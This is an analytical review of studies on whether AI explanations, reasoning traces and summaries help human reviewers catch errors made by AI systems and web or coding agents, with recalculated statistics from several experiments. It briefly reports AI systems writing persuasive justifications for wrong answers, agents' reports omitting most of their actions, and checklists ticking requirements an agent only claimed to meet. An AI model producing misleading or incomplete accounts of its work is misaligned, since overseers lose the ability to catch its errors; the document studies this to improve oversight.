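Another study from the laboratory behind the ratings of R1's reasoning did ask people whether answers were right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave high school graduates eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict and also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

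There were five groups of 25. The table gives the rates for each group, with d′ calculated from them:

| Shown with the answer | Rated helpful | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| R1's reasoning | 56.5% | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.0% | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 72.4% | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 |
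| Arguments for the answer only | 83.0% | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 |

The explanation that people rated most helpful had the lowest error detection rate. R1's reasoning had the lowest helpfulness rating and the highest d′, though the d′ for the arguments on both sides was almost as high.

People also accepted more answers when they found R1's reasoning helpful (87 percent) than when they found it unhelpful (36 percent), but their verdicts were correct less often (56 percent compared with 67 percent). The reasoning may have persuaded them, or they may have called it helpful because they already believed the answer. Either way, a high helpfulness rating was poor evidence that they had judged the answer well.

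In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read R1's reasoning had the same overall accuracy, 60.4 percent, as people who read the arguments on both sides. People who read the summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

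Their main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = missed errors / (missed errors + correct acceptances)

False trust depends on both how well reviewers spot errors and how suspicious they are overall. In the invented example, false trust is about 16 percent for A and 13 percent for C, so C looks better even though its reviewers are slightly worse at telling correct from incorrect work. In the study, false trust was highest, at 47.3 percent, among people who saw no explanation. This contradicts the statement in the paper's introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations raised false trust.

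The differences between the groups are uncertain. Each group gave about 100 verdicts on wrong answers and 100 on right ones, so the standard error of each d′ is roughly 0.18, before accounting for each person having given eight verdicts. The gap between 0.54 and 0.57 is too small to be evidence of a difference, and even the gap between 0.16 and 0.57 could be due to chance.

The researchers also chose problems that participants could not check for themselves and asked them to judge only a single answer. Reviewing an agent's work is often easier in one respect, because the reviewer can look at the evidence.

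### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

A reviewer may spot an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from three AI agents, and the researchers planted errors in some of the agents' judgements. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct judgements, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. But they changed their own ratings in only 21 percent of cases with a planted error and 17 percent of cases where the AI was right. Studies therefore need to record what reviewers do as well as what they think of the output.

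Review time matters too. Suppose that in the invented example a review takes two minutes with explanation A and six with B. B's reviewers catch 12 errors in ten hours, and A's catch 6 in three hours and twenty minutes. Each extra error caught with B therefore takes more than an hour of additional review, which is worthwhile for a flaw in a drug trial but not for a mistake in a pizza order.

Researchers can also measure reviewers' confidence when wrong by asking how sure they are of each verdict and averaging the answers over the verdicts that turned out to be wrong. Two groups might each miss eight errors, with one group 95 percent sure of each of those verdicts and the other 55 percent sure. If an office has a colleague recheck every verdict given with less than 70 percent confidence, the colleague would look again at all eight errors the less certain group missed and none of those the other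 group missed.

For numerical results, reviewers can move part of the way towards the agent's answer. Weight of Advice measures how far they move:

Weight of Advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (agent's answer − first estimate)

Suppose that before seeing the agent's answer, the family guesses the passes will save $80. The agent reports $140, and the family settles on $125. They moved $45 of the $60 between their guess and the agent's figure, so the Weight of Advice is 45/60, or 0.75. A value of 0 means they ignored the agent, and 1 means they adopted its figure. The formula does not work if their first guess equals the agent's answer.

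A weight of 0.75 would be too low if $140 were correct. If the youth price is $20, the saving is $100 and the ideal weight is one third. Palod and colleagues cite earlier researchers who criticised the measure because it does not capture whether people can tell good advice from bad. Reporting it separately for right and wrong answers partly addresses this criticism. A helpful explanation should raise the weight people give to right answers and lower the weight they give to wrong ones.

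None of these measures shows whether the explanation gave reviewers what they needed, which matters most for assumptions. Call an assumption consequential if replacing it with a plausible alternative would change the result enough to matter to the user. Two further measures then describe the explanation itself:

Disclosure recall = consequential assumptions disclosed / all consequential assumptions

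Disclosure precision = consequential assumptions disclosed / all assumptions disclosed

Suppose the aquarium agent made three consequential assumptions, about the youth price, the day of the visit and the family's residency. Its report lists eight assumptions, including the youth price and the day, but the other six are trivial, such as that prices are in US dollars. Recall is 2/3 (67 percent) and precision is 2/8 (25 percent). The agent could raise recall to 100 percent by listing everything it took for granted, but precision would fall and the family might stop reading before they reached the line about residency.

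Recall is hard to measure because someone other than the agent has to list all the consequential assumptions. In one Magentic-UI task, the agent priced museum memberships as if the user wanted to bring no guests. An evaluator who never brings guests could easily leave that assumption off the list. Recall also weights every omission equally, even though the assumption missing from the aquarium agent's report, about where the family lives, could determine whether the passes are worth buying.

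## Whether a plausible explanation makes reviewers accept wrong answers

Most research on overreliance concerns people who receive a single answer from an AI, such as a diagnosis or the solution to a puzzle. Wrong advice can greatly reduce accuracy in these experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

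Training in AI does not remove the effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 AI-trained physicians diagnosed cases with help from a language model. Physicians who received recommendations with errors scored 14 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, than those who received recommendations without errors (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

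Both experiments compared right advice with wrong advice, so they show how strongly advice influences people. Researchers can measure what an explanation adds only by giving people the same wrong answer with and without the explanation.

### The same answer with and without an explanation

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right in 73 percent of cases, explanations would improve overall accuracy unless they lowered accuracy by more than 17 points in the remaining cases. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy could therefore adopt the explanations without noticing the extra mistakes in cases where the AI was wrong.

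In another experiment, evaluators screened real entries to a social impact competition. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a language model's recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions when given without explanations. The same recommendations with a narrative explanation did not, although evaluators followed them more often and challenged the wrong ones less.

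Earlier work had already made researchers doubt that explanations help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people and an AI together did better than either alone on every task, but explanations helped no more than displaying the AI's confidence. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, conclude from this and similar studies that explanations appear to make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Signal detection theory would predict this pattern if an explanation raised a reviewer's threshold for rejecting an answer without making errors easier to recognise.

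*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that language models asked to justify incorrect answers wrote convincing explanations, often by reframing the question or picking out details that favoured the answer. The people who judged these explanations often disagreed with one another, so their ratings are only a rough measure of how convincing the explanations were.

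Some experiments have found little or no harm. Among the explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, only one-sided arguments had slightly lower error detection than no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports on about 200 people who received an AI's advice with an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. Self-reported reliance on the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

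This question is hard to answer partly because few experiments vary how persuasive an explanation is. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers usually measure persuasiveness as an outcome instead. People who get an explanation have more to read and more information than people who don't, so a difference between the groups may have little to do with persuasion.

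### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a different account, in which people accept wrong answers largely because checking them doesn't seem worth the effort. Someone who gets an answer from an AI can accept it, or spend time and mental effort checking it or doing the task alone. People weigh that time and effort, often unconsciously, against what they gain from being right. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking noticeably quicker or easier.

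In many earlier experiments, explanations did not make an AI's answers much easier to check. Checking an answer to a reading comprehension question took about as much reading as answering the question. When the task was to estimate the calories in a meal from a photo, the AI's explanation listed the calories in each ingredient, and judging that list was about as hard as estimating the total.

A simple formula captures the choice. Let p be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the answer is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L the loss from accepting it and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

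p × q × L > k

Suppose the family with the aquarium passes thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the agent's answer is wrong, expects a check to catch 80 percent of mistakes, and would lose $100 if a mistake went uncaught. Checking is then worth 0.25 × 0.8 × $100, or $20, to them. Searching the trace takes 20 minutes, which they value at $10, so they do it. But if a confident summary persuades them that the chance of a mistake is only 5 percent, checking is worth $4 to them and they skip it. If the agent also puts each price next to a screenshot of the page it came from, the check might take two minutes, or $1 of their time, and would be worth doing even at 5 percent.

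An explanation can therefore increase overreliance by lowering p and reduce it by lowering k. Experiments that compare giving an explanation with giving none measure the net effect, which may be one reason their results differ.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 participants. Online workers had to find the exit of an easy, medium or hard maze with help from a simulated AI that proposed an exit and was sometimes wrong. Some workers saw only the proposed exit, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation that took the most work to follow was a list of turn-by-turn directions. Others showed the AI's route in red on the maze. In one version the red line stopped where the route hit a wall, and in the simplest version the route was red up to the wall and blue after it.

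*AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, summarizes the results. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any difficulty, because checking them took as much work as solving the maze. On easy mazes, even the drawn routes made no difference, because workers could find the exit themselves. On harder mazes, overreliance fell when the drawing showed that the AI's route crossed a wall. The effect was greatest on the hardest mazes, and more obvious markings, such as the change of colour, reduced overreliance more.

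Workers also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them a larger bonus. In another experiment, they could solve mazes alone or give up some of their pay for the AI's help. They valued the help more when the maze was hard, and valued a drawn route more than written directions.

These experiments are good evidence that some explanations reduce overreliance. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because the explanation is a line showing the AI's exact route, and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Few explanations of real AI systems are so much easier to check than the task is to do. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that "maybe we need to build" such explanations.

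### Fluent explanations and bare probabilities

A paragraph of reasons takes longer to read than a probability, but it may contain a claim that the reader can check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of support in two of its three experiments. The first two experiments used RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which the solver chooses the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes from a set of options.

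The first experiment tested only explanations. The 27 participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a paragraph by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap over the puzzle. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after people saw the AI's answer but did not rise further after the explanation (48.8 percent). Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Some of that increase in confidence may come from looking at the same puzzle a third time, since nobody did so without an explanation.

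In the second experiment, the researchers divided 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked without the AI. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability that the AI gave to each option. Everyone attempted ten hard puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The researchers measured recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. Recovery was 16.2 percent with written explanations and 37.5 percent with probabilities.

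Each group faced 80 wrong answers in total, so these rates correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries. The first version of the paper, *The Persuasion Paradox*, warned that narrative explanations can strengthen people's reliance on AI and sometimes make their decisions worse. The current version, which drops that title, is more cautious and reports that recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups with AI support (p = .055). If the kind of support made no difference, gaps this large would arise by chance between 5 and 6 percent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 percent limit. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that fluent explanations hide errors, but doesn't establish that they do.

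The comparison is also indirect because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers with written explanations, while a different model, DCNet, supplied those with probabilities. The models may have made different mistakes, some easier to spot than others. Recovery is also a stricter measure than error detection, because it excludes people who reject the AI's wrong answer but then pick another wrong option. Many people who doubted the AI could still have failed to find the right answer, since people working alone solved only 24.6 percent of these puzzles.

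The third experiment reversed the ranking. Eighty people, again in groups of 20, answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the AI's answers, and four in ten were again wrong.

| Shown to participants | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
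| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than increase agreement. Their overall accuracy was significantly higher than that of every other group. The evidence that they corrected more wrong answers is less certain, because the paper reports identical test statistics for this result and for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error. Even this group left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

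In their first version, Cohen and colleagues attributed the contrast to the form of the tasks. A reader can compare a written argument with a written question step by step, but has to translate a description of shapes back into an image. This fits the cost-benefit account, since the same kind of explanation would make checking easier in only one of the tasks. But the form of the tasks can't fully explain the contrast, because the experts' explanations were also in words and helped much less.

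The first version also suggested why probabilities helped so little on the LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong, so people could learn almost nothing from the probability about whether the answer was correct. On the puzzles, the probabilities varied more and tracked the model's accuracy more closely.

### Slowing reviewers down, asking them first and training them

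If people accept wrong answers because accepting is effortless, designers can add cognitive forcing functions, which push people to think before they decide, for instance by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which these functions led people to accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. Much of the effect seems to come from making people more suspicious of all predictions, though forcing may still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a false rejection.

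Another remedy is for people to form their own view before they see the AI's, so that they can compare the two and look closely at where they differ. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a GPT-4 system, tested with 70 US physicians, that can work this way. The doctor assesses the case first, and the system then sets out where its view and the doctor's agree and differ, and criticises both.

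People who form an opinion before seeing an AI's may still abandon it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their own. The two differed in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 79.2 percent of these. Of the diagnoses they adopted, 95.9 percent were correct. But the clinician's first diagnosis was right in at most 46 of the disagreements, and in 13 of those the final diagnosis was wrong. Professors accepted the AI's diagnosis less often (65.8 percent) than senior residents did (84.0 percent). The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's diagnosis first, so it can't establish whether committing to an answer made clinicians less likely to switch.

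Practice at finding an AI's errors could help more, by teaching people which mistakes to expect. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this at Delft University of Technology with 234 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Each person first decided alone, then saw the AI's verdict with ten influential words highlighted and could change their answer.

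All participants except a control group also completed a debugging exercise. They read eight reviews, adjusted highlights that seemed misleading and said whether the AI's verdict was right. After each review, they learned whether the verdict was correct and which highlights they should have changed. The researchers balanced the exercise to show both the AI's strengths and its weaknesses, so half of the verdicts were wrong and half of the explanations were uninformative. Different groups saw the reviews in random order, from the AI's best work to its worst, or from worst to best.

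The exercise made people rely on the AI less, but it did not make their reliance more appropriate or improve their estimates of how often the AI was right. He et al. suspect that people who saw the AI's weaknesses early came to underestimate it, and that overconfidence in their own ability made this worse. The mix of examples may also have taught people to expect far too many errors. A realistic mix would avoid that but take much longer, because if an AI is wrong one time in twenty, a trainee would have to go through about 80 results to see four errors.

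### From a single answer to a long run

The cost-benefit account applies to agents with little change. A full trace is like the turn-by-turn directions through the maze, because checking it can take as long as doing the task. At thirty seconds a step, a fifty-step trace takes 25 minutes to check. A ticket price shown next to its source screenshot is more like the route in two colours, because the reviewer can see at a glance whether the price matches. The puzzle solvers in Cohen and colleagues' study became more confident without becoming more accurate, and the same might happen to a reviewer who has read a long trace.

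Reviewers may have less reason to check agents' work than they had to check the AI's answers in these experiments, where it was often wrong in three or four cases out of ten. If the chance of an error falls from 40 percent to 4 percent, a check is worth a tenth as much, and a sensible reviewer will skip more of them. But an agent's error can do more damage than a wrong answer to a puzzle, which makes checking more worthwhile.

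Once reviewers notice an error, though, they may find it easier to correct when they are reviewing an agent. A person who rejects a wrong answer to a puzzle still has to solve the puzzle, whereas a reviewer who notices that an agent guessed a ticket price can send it back to look for the real one. Low recovery rates on hard puzzles may therefore understate how well reviewers can correct an agent's errors.

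Experiments with single answers are a poor guide to whether reviewers will notice an agent's assumptions. In a maze task, all the walls are on the screen and the exit is the same for everyone. But comparing an agent's work with the aquarium's website can't reveal a wrong guess about where the family lives. In the formula, q is close to zero for this mistake, so making the check take less effort does not help.

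Forming one's own view first is also hard when an agent does the work, because a user who has handed over hours of it can't do it all beforehand just to have something to compare. But before reading the result, the family could take a minute to write down where they live, when they would visit and roughly what they expect a child's ticket to cost. They would then be more likely to stop at a line about non-resident prices, if the agent had included one.

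## Whether seeing the agent's steps helps reviewers find errors

Few experiments have tested how well people catch an agent's errors when they can see its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran the three most detailed ones with Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. They watched people work with the ordinary trace, tried three shorter ways of presenting a run, and then tested a new display against the ordinary trace. No group saw the answer alone, so the studies can't establish how much seeing the steps helps.

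### Reviewing with the ordinary trace

Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once, which encouraged them to leave one agent working while they looked at another. The tasks were the aquarium comparison, putting a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart, and saving every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to an alphabetical list.

Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants working with the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list in five of ten and the aquarium saving in ten of twelve. The marking was generous because an agent's default choice counted as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so an unnoticed assumption about residency did not make a result wrong. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the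 section's heading was visible on the screen.

People who noticed a problem often could not fix it. None of the three who spotted the guessed youth price arrived at the correct saving. The two who noticed the assumption about residency asked for residents' prices, but Magentic-UI did not provide them. Others saw a flaw but accepted the result. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes, knew that one was missing and called the list "probably good enough."

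Nine of the twelve people found the reasoning text, plans and screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Four concentrated on the final result, and four looked deeper only if something in the result seemed wrong. Waiting for the result to look wrong works poorly for errors such as the guessed price, which can leave the total looking plausible. Three people doubted what the agent was doing but chose not to check. One of them saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

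Nobody in the study was going to buy the passes, so participants had less reason to check than a real family would. They were also using the system for the first time. But they could see the full trace and knew researchers were watching, which should have made them more careful than usual.

### Three ways to shorten a run

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of a run:

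- **Flowchart** shows the main actions as boxes in order, with a frame around actions that the agent repeated, such as looking up reviews for each of six hikes.
- **Citation** is a short text that gives the answer, the justification and an overview of the process. Underlined phrases open the screenshots that support them.
- **Specification** mostly leaves out the process. It lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent met, and the assumptions that affect the answer.

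In this Wizard-of-Oz study, people prepared by hand what a finished system would generate. In all three designs, clicking an item opened screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace was available beside them. The twelve participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined that they had given the agent a question and come back to a finished answer. With each design, they judged three answers, two of which were wrong. They could say that an answer was right, that it was wrong or that they had too little information to tell.

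The table shows the results, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages. Those percentages imply that each design is missing one verdict on a wrong answer.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average review time | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
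| Average preference rank, out of 4 | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| Average rank for help with checking | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 |

Participants caught the most errors with Specification and preferred it, but their reviews took more than two minutes longer. Dividing the errors caught by the total review time gives about 3.2 errors an hour with Citation, 2.9 with Specification and 2.4 with Flowchart. Participants turned to the full trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. Some of Specification's advantage may therefore come from people reading the trace because the list left them unsure. The researchers suggest testing whether the context missing from the list makes reviewers think harder.

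The comparison is weak because each design had its own questions. With Specification, one wrong answer listed five gyms near a museum in West Virginia when only two belonged on the list. With Flowchart, one wrong answer linked to the wrong database for the dog genome. The gym error may have been easier to catch, since anyone can look up distances on a map. The marking also differed, as "Too little information" counted as catching the error for both wrong answers shown with Citation, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. Even with identical questions, chance could greatly affect a comparison based on 23 verdicts per design. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between Flowchart and Specification runs from −2 to 54 percentage points.

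The fourth option participants ranked was the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. They liked it least on average (3.00), but the eight who also ranked the options by how well they would support checking put it first (2.00) because of its detail. They seem to have wanted the detail available without having to read it all.

### When the process looks reasonable

When asked why they had accepted a wrong answer, six of the twelve participants said the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote that they would have followed a similar process. Others cited the evidence shown, and one wrote that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of."

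But wrong answers can come from reasonable processes too. A flowchart of the aquarium task could look the same whether the agent had found the youth price or guessed it.

An overview can still reveal that a whole step is missing. One task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had not read the reviews to see whether their writers had children. Someone who knows how the task should be done can quickly find such a gap in a flowchart. Mistakes within a step that the agent did take are much harder to spot.

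Removing the process caused other difficulties. One participant complained that in Specification the "context is very torn apart." Another explained that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, which is hard to see in Citation because the text may present the steps in reverse order.

Participants wrote these explanations after giving their verdicts and may have been justifying decisions they had made for other reasons, so the explanations don't prove that the process persuaded anyone. Participants also cited a reasonable process when they correctly accepted an answer. The low detection rate with Flowchart fits the idea that process overviews encourage overreliance, but harder questions could also explain it.

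### A checklist linked to the trace

The third study was a better test. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a new display, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the sets and displays. One question asked what four adults and a student would save with annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art if they visited five times. The agent answered $195, but the correct answer was $265. Another asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined. The agent named one of the three members who fit that description.

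The new display kept the whole trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking an item scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. They decided whether the answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

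Participants judged 72.9 percent of answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 77.1 percent with the new display. The researchers measure such differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results and corrects for small samples. They count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate.

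### Thirteen of 24 errors in both conditions

The paper does not report how many errors people caught or how many right answers they rejected. The figures below for both are calculated from its table of results, which gives average times and confidence ratings for each type of verdict.

In each condition, twelve people judged four answers each, giving 24 verdicts on wrong answers and 24 on right ones. They were correct in 35 of the 48 verdicts (72.92 percent) with the ordinary trace and 37 (77.08 percent) with the new display. The table lists false rejections only for the ordinary trace, with an average confidence of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two verdicts rated 1 and 2. So people accepted 22 of the right answers with the ordinary trace and all 24 with the new display, which means they caught 13 errors in each condition (35 − 22 and 37 − 24).

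| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 13 | 13 |
| Errors missed | 11 | 11 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 | 0 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 | 24 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |

The reported times provide a check. If the counts for the ordinary trace are right, weighting the average time for each type of verdict by its count should reproduce the overall average:

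(13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 2 × 151.31 + 22 × 208.39) / 48 = 232.87 seconds

This exactly matches the overall average in the paper. The same calculation for the new display gives 221.28 seconds, again an exact match, and the counts also reproduce the overall confidence ratings in both conditions.

Reviewers therefore apparently caught 54 percent of the errors with either display, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false rejections. The new display may still have affected error detection, because with 24 wrong answers in each condition, the true difference could be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction. Two verdicts are also too few to establish that the new display reduced false rejections. With the usual correction for a rate of zero, d′ rises from about 1.4 to 2.2, but this mostly reflects how much d′ can change when false rejections are rare.

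### Faster, but more confident when wrong

When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace, which is the basis for the paper's statement that people found errors faster. The effect is medium-sized (g = −0.65), but its confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. The comparison also covers only the errors that people caught, which may have differed between conditions. Across all verdicts, participants were 12 seconds faster on average with the new display (g = −0.29, interval −1.95 to 1.26).

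More worryingly, when reviewers missed an error, their average confidence in the verdict was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). Of the nine effects for which the paper gives an interval, this is the only one whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does. The calculation also treats the verdicts as independent, but twelve people made all 22 of these mistakes, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

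Confidence was also a poorer guide to whether an accepted answer was right with the new display than with the ordinary trace. With the ordinary trace, people were much more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the new display, their confidence was almost the same for right answers (4.71) and wrong ones (4.82). Rechecking low-confidence acceptances would therefore have found many of the missed errors with the ordinary trace, but would have been little help with the new display.

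A larger study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), also found reviewers who were confident and wrong. In it, 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants could read the code, run it and question the agent, and were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

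Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary how the agent explained its work, so their study can't show whether a particular display raises confidence. But a passed check may have reassured participants much as a green tick would. Time spent on a task was a better sign of success than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though fixing a defect also takes time.

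### Green ticks, web searches and expert users

The green ticks in the Magentic-UI study may have helped hide errors. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had falsely reported meeting it. Half of the participants said they had relied heavily on the requirements, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence. A checklist from an independent checker that compared each requirement with the screenshots might have done better.

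In other ways, the handmade material probably made the design look better than it would in a working product. A person chose which passages to highlight and matched them with the right screenshots. A product would have to do this automatically and would sometimes highlight the wrong passage or leave out an assumption.

Participants could search the web freely, which makes the results harder to interpret. Many did the task themselves, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Someone who has looked up the museum's prices can reject the agent's figure with either display. The rate of 54 percent therefore partly measures how well people do the task on their own. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so reviewers might catch fewer errors outside the study.

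The participants were also unusual in that they all worked for one technology firm and had used agents before. In the programming study, beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Knowing the subject may therefore help a reviewer more than knowing the tool, and the employees' familiarity with agents may have helped them less than one would expect.

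### Too much detail and too little

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a trace detailed enough to reveal errors is too long to read, but a summary can hide those errors. Other research supports both conclusions.

Coding agents' final reports leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these reports with logs of the agents' actions, using a collection of 5,851 sessions with real developers. A typical report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name types of action, such as reading a file or running a command. Many of the missing actions must have been too trivial to report. But the reports covered no more of the work in sessions where a person later had to correct the agent.

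The full record often contains what a reviewer needs to find an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72 percent of failed runs contained information that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. A person reading the whole record might have acted on it, but would still have had to recognise which detail mattered. The paper also reports that when people pick the decisive step in a failed run, they often choose a step after the wrong belief entered the plan.

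Even careful readers can disagree about what a trace shows. An agent that runs the same calculation twice, for example, may be checking the result or stuck in a loop. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), annotators judged from traces whether an agent had really verified its work. Their agreement was only 0.29 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

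Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped an agent's displayed reasoning or stopped reading it because it was too long or took too much attention. One said that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI."

Watching the agent live has its own drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied dark patterns, designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for them when supervising a web agent. But this was largely because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, which suggests greater suspicion more than better recognition of manipulation. The split screen showing the agent's plan beside its actions also divided their attention.

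A better layout can make a long trace much easier to use. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, tested VibeTrace, a tool that shows a coding agent's run as a branching tree. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about real runs, five with the tree and five with an ordinary text log. With the tree, they answered 95 percent correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76 percent and 100 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

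These gains are far larger than those in the Magentic-UI study, probably because the task was different. People knew from the questions what to look for, such as where an error had occurred or what had caused it, but a reviewer who has just received an answer doesn't know whether there is an error. Yan and colleagues also built the tool and wrote the questions. In one example, the tree marked three errors in red: a search tool had hit its usage limit, a command was too long, and the agent had called a tool incorrectly. Software reports failures like these automatically, but a guessed ticket price causes no failure and would probably not appear in red.

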